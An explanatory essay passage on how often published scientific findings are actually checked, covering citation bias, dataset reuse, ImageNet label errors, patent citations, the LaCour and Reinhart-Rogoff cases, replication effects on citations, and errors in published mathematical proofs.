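Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg found that 95 per cent of the citation chains he followed passed through four reviews by one research group. These reviews contained no new data on the claim, but they directed readers to the supportive experiments.

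Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One paper had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. A suggestion that the protein "may represent early changes" was later cited as the source for a statement that it appears before other damage. Similar distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health, so they may also have influenced which studies received money.

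Greenberg reports that the number of supportive citation chains grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007. This exaggerates the growth of the belief, because one new citation to a well-connected review can create thousands of chains. The number of supportive citations grew only sevenfold. Greenberg studied only one claim and did no experiments to test it, so the study cannot show how often citations mislead a field in this way.

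*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation frequently cited each other, while a paper questioning its effectiveness received only two citations in the network. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that a preference for citing supportive work also undermines attempts to correct entrenched errors, such as the theory that people have different learning styles.

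### What a citation count can stand for

A citation count is a rough upper limit on how many papers have checked a finding, since published checks normally cite the original. The limit is useful for a paper with two citations, but not for one with 600. A high count makes it more likely that someone has tested the finding, but does not show whether anyone did or what they found. In the myositis case, researchers had tested the claim and published contrary results, yet a count of citations to the supportive papers would have made the claim look well established.

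Researchers nevertheless treat citation counts as a sign of quality. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a randomly chosen 15 per cent of their respondents how often each paper had been cited before asking them to rate it. For papers in the less cited half of their field, seeing the count lowered the average overall quality rating by about three percentile points. Validity ratings fell less, and that drop could have been due to chance. These respondents had already cited the papers, so the effect may be larger on people who come across a paper for the first time.

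To know whether a finding has been checked, a reader has to look at what the citing papers say about it, especially in their results and discussion sections. In the immunology articles that Catalini and colleagues studied, 84 per cent of negative citations were in the results and discussion, compared with 42 per cent of other citations. About one in 21 citations in those sections was negative, but only about one in 150 elsewhere.

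## How much research is reused in later data, methods, patents and treatments

Besides data, code and tests, researchers reuse laboratory materials, methods, estimates of the size of an effect, and explanations of how something works. Reuse is better evidence than a citation that someone has worked with the research itself, since nobody can analyse a dataset they have only seen in a reference list. But it is weaker evidence than a test for judging whether a paper's finding is true, because researchers can successfully use part of a paper even if its finding is false, as with the borrowed arithmetic test.

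### Shared datasets

The best evidence on how often data is reused comes from genetics, where researchers have long deposited measurements of gene activity in a public archive. *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* searched for later papers by other teams using these datasets. Nearly all the datasets from 2001 had been reused at least once, but only about 20 per cent of those deposited between 2003 and 2007 had been. The true share is probably much higher, because the search covered only papers in one free archive, PubMed Central, and detected reuse only if the paper gave the dataset's identification number.

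Much sharing also bypasses archives. In the survey *Researcher Perspectives on Publication and Peer Review of Data*, 168 respondents had shared data, 87 per cent of them by email or other direct contact. Ninety-eight of the 168 (58 per cent) knew that someone had reused their data, and 61 (36 per cent) knew of a published paper that resulted. These figures count researchers rather than datasets, so the 98 would include someone who shared ten datasets and knew of only one being reused.

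Download counts are available for far more datasets but give less information about each one. In *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025) examined Zenodo, a general research archive, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and data. In 2024, 87 per cent of Zenodo datasets and 83 per cent of those on Hugging Face had fewer than 100 downloads. These figures don't show that the datasets are growing "unused", as the paper describes them, because ninety downloads could include several serious projects. Automated programs might also account for most of the downloads of a dataset with thousands.

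The way researchers draw a sample can also make reuse in a field look common. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 204 papers on educational data, which used 172 datasets. Of these, 116 (67 per cent) came from an earlier source. But the review started from datasets that were in use, so it cannot show how many others were never used. Few of the datasets it found appeared often. Two that had won a prize in the field were used six times each, and another winner only once.

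### Machine learning's favourite datasets

Machine-learning researchers reuse data constantly, because they usually judge a new method by its score on a *benchmark*, a shared dataset with a fixed task. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that from 2015 to 2020, researchers working on the same task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, many of which had been made for a different task. Koch said in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that out of roughly 400 institutions that had created datasets, about a dozen accounted for at least half of all use, mostly through one or two datasets each.

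Other counts from the same period also show use concentrated in a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets were used by as many papers as the other 90 per cent. In computer vision, the top 5 per cent were used by as many papers as the rest. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the same imbalance in research on systems that suggest products or films, partly because some datasets there belong to companies that never released them, so outsiders could not reuse them.

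In the newest count, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that each introduced a new dataset of real driving. A few datasets received the overwhelming majority of citations, while hundreds were cited rarely or never. The three most popular cover only a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of use, but datasets go uncited for practical reasons that would also discourage use: download links break, file formats differ, and researchers expect reviewers to ask for results on the familiar benchmarks.

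The neglected datasets could reveal errors that the popular ones don't. Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model on two of them, one recorded in bad weather in northern Europe and the other in India. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give priority. They present only selected examples, so the test doesn't show how often the model fails, but more papers using the three most popular datasets would not have covered those conditions.

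Reuse is less concentrated in some fields. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and maps, and found that they used 401 benchmarks, with an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. About a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. This creates the opposite problem from the one in self-driving research, because nobody may ever notice the faults in a benchmark that only one paper uses.

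Use of code is harder to measure, because someone can download a program and run it without leaving any public trace. Researchers often count stars instead, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub click to bookmark a project. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models with other papers on language-model safety. The benchmark papers tended to have more stars but did not clearly differ on citation-based measures. Popularity among programmers can therefore differ from popularity among authors, and neither shows that anyone ran the code.

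### Papers behind patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of how it works. Patents often cite research papers, and these citations are the usual large-scale measure of whether industry uses science.

Few papers are cited in patents. Taylor's study of open access found that by February 2023, patents had cited between about 3 and 8 per cent of articles from 2011 in science, engineering and medicine, depending on the field and on whether the article was free to read. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found little overlap between the papers most cited by patents and those most cited by other papers.

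Far more papers are connected to patents when indirect links are counted. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced chains of citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. If a patent cites paper A, and paper A cites paper B, B is two steps from the patent. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80 per cent were connected to a later patent by such a chain, typically two to four steps away.

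It would be easy to conclude that inventors have put four fifths of cited research to use, and that false findings among it would have caused inventions to fail. But each step in a chain may be a citation that made no difference. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, cite surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the papers cited in their patents had not been important to the invention. Among references from one paper to another, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 17.6 per cent had a major influence. If the two figures are independent, the chance that both steps of a two-step chain mattered is between 5 and 9 per cent:

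0.30 × 0.176 ≈ 0.05, and 0.50 × 0.176 ≈ 0.09

With a third step, the figure falls to between 1 and 2 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the surveys asked different questions and a paper may be connected to patents by many chains, any of which could be real.

Even if every step in a chain of citations mattered, the invention might not depend on the finding being true. Suppose a company patents a wristband that reminds pupils to take a walk. The patent cites a review of exercise in schools, which cites the walking study. The walking study may have been the reason for the review, and the review may have given the inventors their idea, but the wristband would still work as a reminder even if walking did not improve arithmetic.

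Many patent citations exist for legal reasons. Inventors have to disclose earlier work that bears on their claim to novelty, and examiners and attorneys add more. Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, therefore separate the references on a patent's front page, often added by attorneys and examiners, from those in the body text, mostly added by the inventors. They also compared the wording of patents with the abstracts of the papers cited. Papers that were free to read in established subscription journals were cited especially often, but papers in fully open-access journals matched the patents' content at least as closely. Patents seem more likely to cite papers that are easier to find, even when other papers are just as relevant.

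Patent citations also miss a great deal of reuse. According to Arts and Melluso, 30 to 65 per cent of patents whose inventors say they relied on research cite no papers. They instead searched 7.7 million US patents for phrases that first appeared in a research paper, such as "monoclonal antibody". Only 22 per cent of the patents cited a paper, but 96 per cent contained at least one of these phrases. On average, the phrases had first appeared in print 46 years before the patent application, compared with ten years for cited papers.

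This method finds reuse that citations miss, but it can count the mere mention of a term as reuse. A patent that mentions "polyethylene glycol", a common chemical, need not depend on anything claimed in the paper that first used the name.

Some inventions depend on the papers they cite, including unreliable ones. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* describes a study by Hana Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Of 401 patents that cited a retracted paper, 195 cited one retracted before the application was filed. Kim looked closely at 39 influential patents and judged that 19 relied substantially on the retracted work. The 39 were not a random sample, and journals sometimes retract papers for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of their results. But these patents had passed examination, in which examiners decide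 whether an invention is new and properly described but do not repeat the experiments. The United States has no procedure for retracting a patent.

### Treatments and pooled estimates

A finding has to meet a higher standard to become a treatment, because regulators normally require trials in patients. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals. Each article clearly stated that its discovery might lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had been tested in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, but only one of these treatments was widely used.

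The other 74 discoveries may still have been right. A treatment may go untested because it is too expensive or too toxic, or because no company wants to pay for a trial. Commercial interest clearly mattered, since discoveries moved into clinical research about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry. Discoveries with no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to have one. All the discoveries were chosen because their authors had promised a medical benefit, but some twenty years later no randomised trial had tested that promise for about three quarters of them.

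Medical researchers also reuse findings in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. A study can be included only if somebody else has studied a similar question. In the drug and gene research that Danchev and colleagues examined, at least 83 per cent of claims had each been reported in only one paper, so a meta-analysis could not include them.

In a meta-analysis, the original number directly affects the new result, but a wrong number may look plausible. Suppose the walking study's four-point gain came entirely from its coding error, and four similar studies each found a gain of one point. With equal weights, the average gain is 1.6 points, but it would have been 0.8 if the walking study had correctly reported no effect. Careful analysts repeat the calculation leaving out one study at a time. This would show that the walking study has an unusually large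 effect on the average, but someone would have to go back to the study itself to find the faulty script.

| Kind of reuse | Originals | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in another team's paper (*Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*) | Gene-activity datasets deposited 2003–2007 | About 20%, a minimum |
| Data reused, as far as the sharer knew (*Researcher Perspectives on Publication and Peer Review of Data*) | 168 researchers who had shared data | 58%, or 36% with a published paper |
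| Direct citation in a patent (Taylor) | Articles from 2011 in science, engineering and medicine | About 3–8% |
| Any citation chain to a patent (Ahmadpoor and Jones) | Papers with at least one citation | 80% |
| Randomised trial (*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*) | 101 promising discoveries, 1979–1983 | 27% |
| Licensed treatment (the same) | The same | 5% |

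### The wrong labels in ImageNet

Errors can go unnoticed even in heavily reused data. ImageNet, released in 2009, is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare programs that recognise objects. Its creators gathered candidate pictures for each category from the web, then paid online workers to confirm that the named object was present. A worker asked whether a photograph contained a desk could truthfully say yes, even if most people would have called it a picture of a computer. The standard test consists of 50,000 photographs labelled this way, and only one label counts as correct for each.

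Thousands of papers reported scores on the ImageNet validation set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6 per cent of its labels were wrong, and that the average across ten popular datasets of images, text and sound was at least 3.3 per cent.

They found the errors in two steps. First, a trained model estimated the probability of each possible label for each item, and a program flagged items where the model confidently preferred a label other than the official one. Then people reviewed the flagged items without being told which label was official. This second step was essential, because on average the reviewers confirmed an error in only 51 per cent of cases.

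Anyone who had tested a model on ImageNet could have produced a similar list, since every test shows where the model and the label disagree. But researchers needed only the total score for a paper, and they counted each disagreement as the model's mistake. The wrong labels also affected all the competing models, so they seldom changed which model ranked first. Some researchers had already questioned the labels, and in 2020 a team at Google had people relabel the test pictures. These researchers had also set out to examine the labels, which an ordinary user of ImageNet had little reason to do.

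The errors matter more as models improve. If 6 per cent of labels are wrong, a program that identified every picture correctly would score about 94 per cent, and a program that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Northcutt and colleagues found that smaller models often did better than larger ones with higher official scores when tested on the mislabelled pictures with corrected labels.

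## When building on a finding reveals that it is wrong

A few researchers found the wrong labels in ImageNet by looking for them. Many scientists think such searches are seldom necessary, because someone who builds on a false finding will eventually run into trouble and trace it to its source. If so, it hardly matters that few papers report a replication, since using a finding also tests it.

### The argument that use is the real test

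The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave one version of the argument in *The Republic of Science* (1962). Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge work in their own specialty and neighbouring ones. Because these areas overlap, chains of specialists cover the whole of science. Polanyi was explaining how scientists keep common standards, not how they catch errors, but his account suggests that for any finding, several other scientists are competent to question it.

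In *Science as a Process* (1988), the philosopher David Hull argued that self-interest leads scientists to check the findings where an error would do the most damage. They cannot check everything they use, so they check what their own work depends on, especially when that work goes wrong. In Hull's view, self-interest also explains why scientists punish fabrication more severely than stealing credit, because a fabricated result harms everyone who relies on it, while theft harms the person who did the work.

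Another argument for waiting to replicate findings until others take an interest in them is that most findings interest hardly anyone, so repeating them wastes effort. Lewandowsky (2020), in *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, describes a computer model, built with Klaus Oberauer, of a scientific community under two policies. Under the first, researchers repeat every positive result before publishing it. Under the second, they publish at once, and the community repeats only results that attract interest, roughly the most cited tenth. In simulations of 100 initial experiments, both policies uncovered about the same number of real and interesting effects, but the first needed about ten more experiments. When an accurate theory guided the search, the first policy needed nearly 40 per cent more experiments.

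Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) objects to the implication that social psychology could be a robust science when only a quarter of its findings replicate. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's model supports a narrower claim, because it compares replicating early with replicating late, and in both cases somebody retests the findings that attract interest. It does not simulate a community that builds on interesting findings without retesting them. Sukhtankar found something closer to that in development economics, where about four in five citations went to papers with no known replication. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also wanted journals to publish new results provisionally, with an embargo on citing them, and to withdraw those that failed, which journals do not generally do.

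### Why false findings may go unchallenged

Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, estimated how many published claims in psychology are false and have never been tested by replication. He borrowed an estimate that assumes one in ten of the hypotheses psychologists test is true, and that a study has a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true effect. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 would be true, and 35 of those would give a positive result. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses would also give a positive result. So 45 of the 80 positive results, or 56 per cent, would be false.

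Ioannidis then assumed that replications cover about 4 per cent of findings. On that assumption, 53 per cent of all positive findings are "unchallenged fallacies", and at most 1 per cent are errors that a replication has corrected. He stressed that the 53 per cent is only indicative, and that the true share could be between 30 and 95 per cent, depending on the subfield.

The 4 per cent is a generous reading of Makel and colleagues' count, which includes only papers that mention replication where a database search can find it. It would usually miss a researcher who discovered an error while building on a finding. Ioannidis's estimate therefore shows that studies labelled as replications can correct little, but it doesn't refute Hull, because the mechanism he describes works through ordinary research.

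Ioannidis answers a related argument, that science must correct itself because aircraft fly and people live longer. Such progress shows that some findings are right, but wrong findings can still increase faster than correct ones. Aircraft depend on findings that engineers have used many times, so their success is no evidence about a paper that nobody has used.

Other critics doubt that scientists have the incentives Hull described. Vazire and Holcombe (2021) argue that the usual means of correction, such as peer review and institutional committees, have been inadequate. They propose judging each field by observable signs of self-correction, beginning with transparency. In an earlier essay quoted by Gelman (2014), Holcombe argued that competition for space in prestigious journals had made confirming or correcting other people's discoveries "a losing proposition". A scientist whose project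 turns out to rest on a false result may then gain most by quietly starting another.

Researchers can be reluctant to correct even their own work. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues asked psychologists about their own findings that they no longer believed (*Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 2021). Social Science Space reports that about a quarter of the survey's respondents were concerned about publicly disclosing a loss of confidence. It adds that correcting old work takes time away from new work, and that employers often judge researchers by how much they produce.

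### The steps from use to exposure

Both sides can be right about different findings, because use exposes an error only if several things happen in turn:

1. Someone uses the finding.
2. The use depends on the part that is false.
3. The user sees that something has failed.
4. The user blames the finding and not their own work.
5. The user makes it known.

This sequence can easily fail, as the invented study of five-, ten- and twenty-minute walks shows. When all three groups score alike, the team may conclude that five minutes is enough and not notice a failure. If it does suspect a problem, it may decide that its arithmetic test was too easy. Even if it comes to doubt the original study, it has only an inconclusive experiment to publish.

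For each user, the chance of exposing the error is the product of the last four steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody has measured all four for any field, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 30 per cent of uses depend on the false part, half of those users see a failure, half of these blame the finding, and 30 per cent of the people who blame it say so publicly:

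0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0225, or about 2 per cent

If each of *n* users has this chance *p* of exposing the error, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 4 per cent for two users and 90 per cent for a hundred.

The formula assumes that users are independent, so one user's failure to expose the error is no evidence about the next user's chances. But users of the same finding often share a method, a dataset or a belief about what the result should be. Some errors may also lie in a part of the study that no ordinary use depends on. Suppose half of all false findings are of this kind, and each user of a finding in the other half has a 4.5 per cent chance of exposing the error. The average chance per user is still 2.25 per cent, but a hundred users per finding now expose only about half of the false findings.

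| Independent users | Chance of exposure if all false findings are alike | Chance if half cannot fail in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 37% | 30% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 50% |

Heavy use is therefore less reassuring than the simple formula suggests, though the assumption makes little difference for lightly used findings. Contact between users can also help, because someone who hears that two other laboratories have had the same trouble is more likely to blame the finding.

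Most papers have few users who could take even the second step. The Institute for Progress used survey evidence to estimate how much studies influence the papers that cite them. It estimates that a study with 50 citations, about the median for biology and medicine after 15 years, has a major influence on 7.5 per cent of the citing papers and a very major one on another 2 per cent, or about five papers in total. If each counts as one user, the illustrative numbers give an 11 per cent chance of exposure. For a study with 2,000 citations, the shares are 12 and 3 per cent, or about 300 papers.

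These counts leave out anyone who tried to use the finding, failed and published nothing. Those people know the most about the error, but others can't learn from them unless they report it. The institute has also noted that students who cannot recreate a famous result tend to blame themselves, which would make the fourth step especially unlikely for the findings that people use most.

### A survey that two students could not match

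The best-known case of an extension exposing fraud began in December 2014, when *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, a political scientist. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for over a year. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, also political scientists, wanted to extend the work. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a dated account of what happened next.

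While planning their own study, Broockman and Kalla looked through LaCour's posted data to see what response rates to expect. They were surprised that so many voters had agreed to take part and that the voters' answers hardly varied from one survey to the next. They set their doubts aside and launched a pilot on 6 May 2015. The response rate was well below the 12 per cent that LaCour had reported.

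Broockman and Kalla first thought that LaCour had a better procedure, so on 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed he had used and asked to speak to the employee who had helped him. The firm had never heard of the project or the employee. They then returned to the data with Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale. By the next day, they had found that voters' initial ratings of gay people matched those in a 2012 national survey, although LaCour had described two separate samples from Los Angeles County. The later ratings looked like the first ones with random noise added. Green requested a retraction on 19 May.

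Every step happened in this case, but only narrowly. The pilot failed on its response rate, before the pair had tested whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. If they had copied the idea but recruited voters another way, their extension might well have worked, and it would have looked like support for a study whose data were invented. A year after the retraction, they published a study in which ten-minute conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people. Kalla said in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) that they had since run at least nine or ten replications in various forms.

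Aronow had already co-written a working paper that included the data, and Green had analysed the same posted files for the original article, but neither had noticed a problem. Fabricated data can produce a plausible result for anyone who analyses them without asking where they came from.

The last step was also in doubt, because friends and advisers had urged Broockman to keep his suspicions to himself. He had been uneasy since late 2013, when survey firms told him they could not run such a study on a student's budget. In 2025 he told Retraction Watch that the consequences of criticising existing research remain a big deterrent. He credited the exposure to open data, which few researchers in his field published in 2014.

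### A spreadsheet error and a term paper

Far more influential people used Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on government debt. The paper reported that, on average, the economies of 20 advanced countries grew by 3 to 4 per cent a year when public debt was below 90 per cent of national income, but shrank by 0.1 per cent a year when debt was higher. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) recalculated the last figure as growth of 2.2 per cent.

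The spreadsheet mistake explains only part of the difference. According to the critique as quoted by AlterNet (2014), a formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries and lowered the result by 0.3 percentage points. The rest came from how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries and from years they had left out. For New Zealand, for example, they omitted four high-debt years after the Second World War, and the economy grew by 7.7 to 11.9 per cent in three of them.

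By April 2013, a Google Scholar search found 538 works by other people that mentioned the paper. A budget plan passed by the US House of Representatives cited it as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Herndon and colleagues name senior British and European officials who also cited it often. These politicians may have depended on the finding, but they could not have learned from the results of their policies that it was wrong, because a government that cuts spending and then has slow growth cannot observe how fast its economy would have grown otherwise.

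Thomas Herndon found the problem as a graduate student, while doing an exercise for an econometrics class. He expected to reproduce the numbers and then dispute whether debt had caused the slow growth. When he could not reproduce them, his teacher Robert Pollin assumed Herndon was wrong. "At first, I didn't believe him," Pollin said in an account quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). It took Herndon about a month to persuade him.

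Herndon's failure to reproduce the results did not by itself prove an error, because the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website did not show which series and years they had used. Other people had already tried and failed. He and his colleagues could see what had gone wrong only after the two economists sent him their working spreadsheet in April 2013. The journal's data-sharing rules did not cover the paper because it had appeared in an issue of conference papers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that the journal also accepted no comments on such papers, so the critique was published elsewhere.

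Hundreds of works mentioned the paper over three years without exposing the error. Someone trying to reproduce the paper's numbers exposed it. People still often tell the story as an example of science correcting itself. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged some mistakes but did not give up their broader argument.

### Failures that users cannot see or do not report

Drug companies should be ideal users by Hull's standard. A company that develops a drug based on a published claim, such as that blocking a certain protein shrinks tumours, will lose a lot of money if the claim is false. Companies therefore often repeat the key experiments first. In 2012, Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported the results of such repeats at Amgen. According to the magazine Reason (2016), the company could replicate only six of 53 landmark preclinical studies, or 11 per cent. Florian Prinz and colleagues at Bayer had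 reported in 2011 that published results fully matched the company's own in only about 20 to 25 per cent of 67 projects.

When a result did not hold up, Amgen's scientists tried to contact the original laboratory, and sometimes repeated the experiment under its direction. But neither company's report named the studies that had failed, and Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original authors. Other researchers learned that much of the literature was unreliable, but not which papers to avoid. They also could not judge whether the companies had tested the findings fairly or had chosen unusually doubtful studies. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how much preclinical research is false.

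Begley and Ellis also reported that some of the papers they could not reproduce had given rise to whole fields, with hundreds of publications that expanded on the original without testing its central claim. For instance, if the paper about the tumour protein is wrong and blocking the protein does nothing to tumours, one laboratory can still accurately measure how much of the protein different tumours contain, and another can correctly identify which molecules bind to it. Both may publish their results and cite the original paper as their reason for studying the protein.

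Doctors can rely entirely on a false finding without seeing any sign that it is wrong. According to the Institute for Progress, the fraudulent DECREASE trials made a harmful treatment before surgery look beneficial and influenced medical guidelines, possibly leading to tens of thousands of deaths. Some patients die after surgery anyway, so surgeons who followed the guidelines could detect the harm only by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Most hospitals don't run trials of the guidelines they follow.

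We know about these cases only because somebody eventually spoke up, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often building on a finding exposes errors. They do show which steps can fail. The problem takes a different form in mathematics, where a theorem can be true even when its published proof is wrong.

### Whether later users hear about a failure

Publishing a failure helps later users only if they find it. *Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments on its own articles between 2010 and 2020. These failures should be among the easiest to notice, because they appeared in the same leading economics journal as the originals. Yet economists hardly cited the comments, and the originals' citations did not fall.

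The 2023 working-paper version covers 56 comments on 53 original papers. After a comment appeared, it received an average of seven citations a year, while the original received 74. The original authors cited their own criticised papers in 190 later works, but only 12 per cent of these works also cited the comment. In three journals where authors might be expected to take particular care, 41 of 205 references to the originals also mentioned the comment.

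Some comments confirm the original paper or criticise only a minor part of it, so there is not always a reason to cite them. Ankel-Peters and colleagues therefore read every exchange and rated whether anyone citing the original should also cite the comment. The pattern was the same for comments they considered essential to cite. In their survey, the critics and the original authors often disagreed about how much of the original paper still held, which may be one reason readers do not react. An economist who reads both sides may reasonably go on citing the original.

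Former editors of the journal offered reasons why few people write comments. Orley Ashenfelter thought that comments count for less than other publications in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt suspected that many critics prefer to write a new paper that challenges the old one, sometimes only implicitly.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues looked mainly for a sharp, visible drop in citations, so they could have missed a modest effect. When they tested 40 of the original papers statistically, the citation trend changed significantly after the comment in 23 cases but turned clearly downward in only five. Citations to most papers eventually level off, even without criticism. In a larger study that Ankel-Peters and colleagues describe, Coupé and Reed (2022) accounted for this better by comparing papers that had been replicated with others that had similar earlier citation trends. Their study covered 204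 replications and also found no citation penalty.

Some evidence from psychology suggests that a failed replication has only a small effect on how the original article is cited. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed 98 articles that a large project had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles citing an original also cited the replication. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) examined four findings that large multi-laboratory studies had strongly contradicted. Favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly, but most citing articles did not mention the contradictory result.

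*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides the clearest evidence pointing the other way. Among 228 papers that had failed to replicate, the failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14 per cent, and the decline grew over time. This is compatible with von Hippel's result, because the 98 articles in that study are too few to distinguish a small fall from none. The failed replications may not have caused the decline, since researchers may already have been losing faith in some of these papers.

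The Institute for Progress calls the evidence mixed but uses a larger effect in its own calculations. From two sets of replication studies, it estimates that citations fall by about 10 per cent in the first year after a failed replication and by about 35 per cent after a few years, which still leaves the paper with about two thirds of the citations it would otherwise have received. Falling citations are also an imperfect measure of correction, because these studies do not separate citations that rely on the finding from passing mentions. A 10 per cent fall could mean that most of the researchers who would have built on the finding have dropped it, or that none have.

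Retraction has a much stronger effect: the institute estimates that it reduces citations by about 60 per cent almost immediately and by 80 per cent or more within a few years. Retraction casts more doubt on a paper than a failed replication does, and is also easier to notice, because journals mark it on the paper's web page and reference software often displays a warning. Readers seldom see a link from an original study to its replications. After seeing an earlier version of Ankel-Peters and colleagues' results, the *American Economic Review* agreed to add such links for new comments.

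## Errors in published proofs and how they come to light

A mathematician can check a published theorem without new data or a laboratory, because the proof is supposed to contain the whole argument. A competent reader with enough time can therefore find any mistake in it, whereas nobody could have found the coding error in the invented walking study just by reading the paper.

But mathematicians can also use a theorem without reading its proof, knowing only what it states. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, note that specialists in arithmetic geometry mostly treat two of their important constructions as black boxes. The full details take more than 100 pages. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, using the theorem cannot expose the error, because work that relies on it will still succeed.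 If the theorem is false, a later proof that relies on it may still look normal, because there is no experiment to fail. The user will notice only if the theorem leads to something they already know is false.

Some errors are more serious than others. A theorem may be false in at least one case it is meant to cover. It may be true but have a wrong proof. Or the proof may have a gap that someone can fill without changing the approach.

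Two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Someone who "proves" this by adding 3 and 5, then 7 and 9, has given a wrong proof of a true theorem. A proof that writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and stops at the total, 2a + 2b + 2, has a gap, but one more line can fill it by showing that the total is twice a + b + 1. Trying a few examples can also seem to prove a false theorem, such as that every odd number above 1 is prime, which is true for 3, 5 and 7 but not for 9.

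At first it can be impossible to tell whether a gap in a proof can be repaired. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) recounts that Nick Katz found a gap while refereeing the paper. By September 1994, Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were almost ready to admit defeat. Then Wiles saw how to get an approach from three years earlier to work, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995.

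### How well-known errors came to light

Katz found the gap before publication, in a proof that the whole field was waiting for. Other errors have stayed in print for years.

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He considered a map with one country left to colour, whose neighbours already used all four colours. To free a colour, he swapped two colours, say red and green, along a connected chain of countries. Some arrangements needed two swaps, which Kempe assumed would not interfere with each other. Percy Heawood studied the argument and, in 1890, published a map on which the two swaps do interfere.

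Heawood had not found a map that needs five colours, so the theorem could still be true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first correct proof only in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas and a computer to check 1,834 configurations. Brent adds that another wrong proof, which Peter Tait published in 1880, also stood for 11 years.

In 1910 Max Dehn published a proof of a lemma (a theorem used mainly as a step towards others) about loops in three-dimensional space. Roughly, if a loop is the edge of a disc that crosses itself only away from its edge, then the loop is also the edge of a disc that doesn't cross itself. Hellmuth Kneser noticed a gap in the proof in 1929, while doing his own research on three-dimensional spaces. The lemma was true, but nobody had a valid proof until Christos Papakyriakopoulos found one in 1957.

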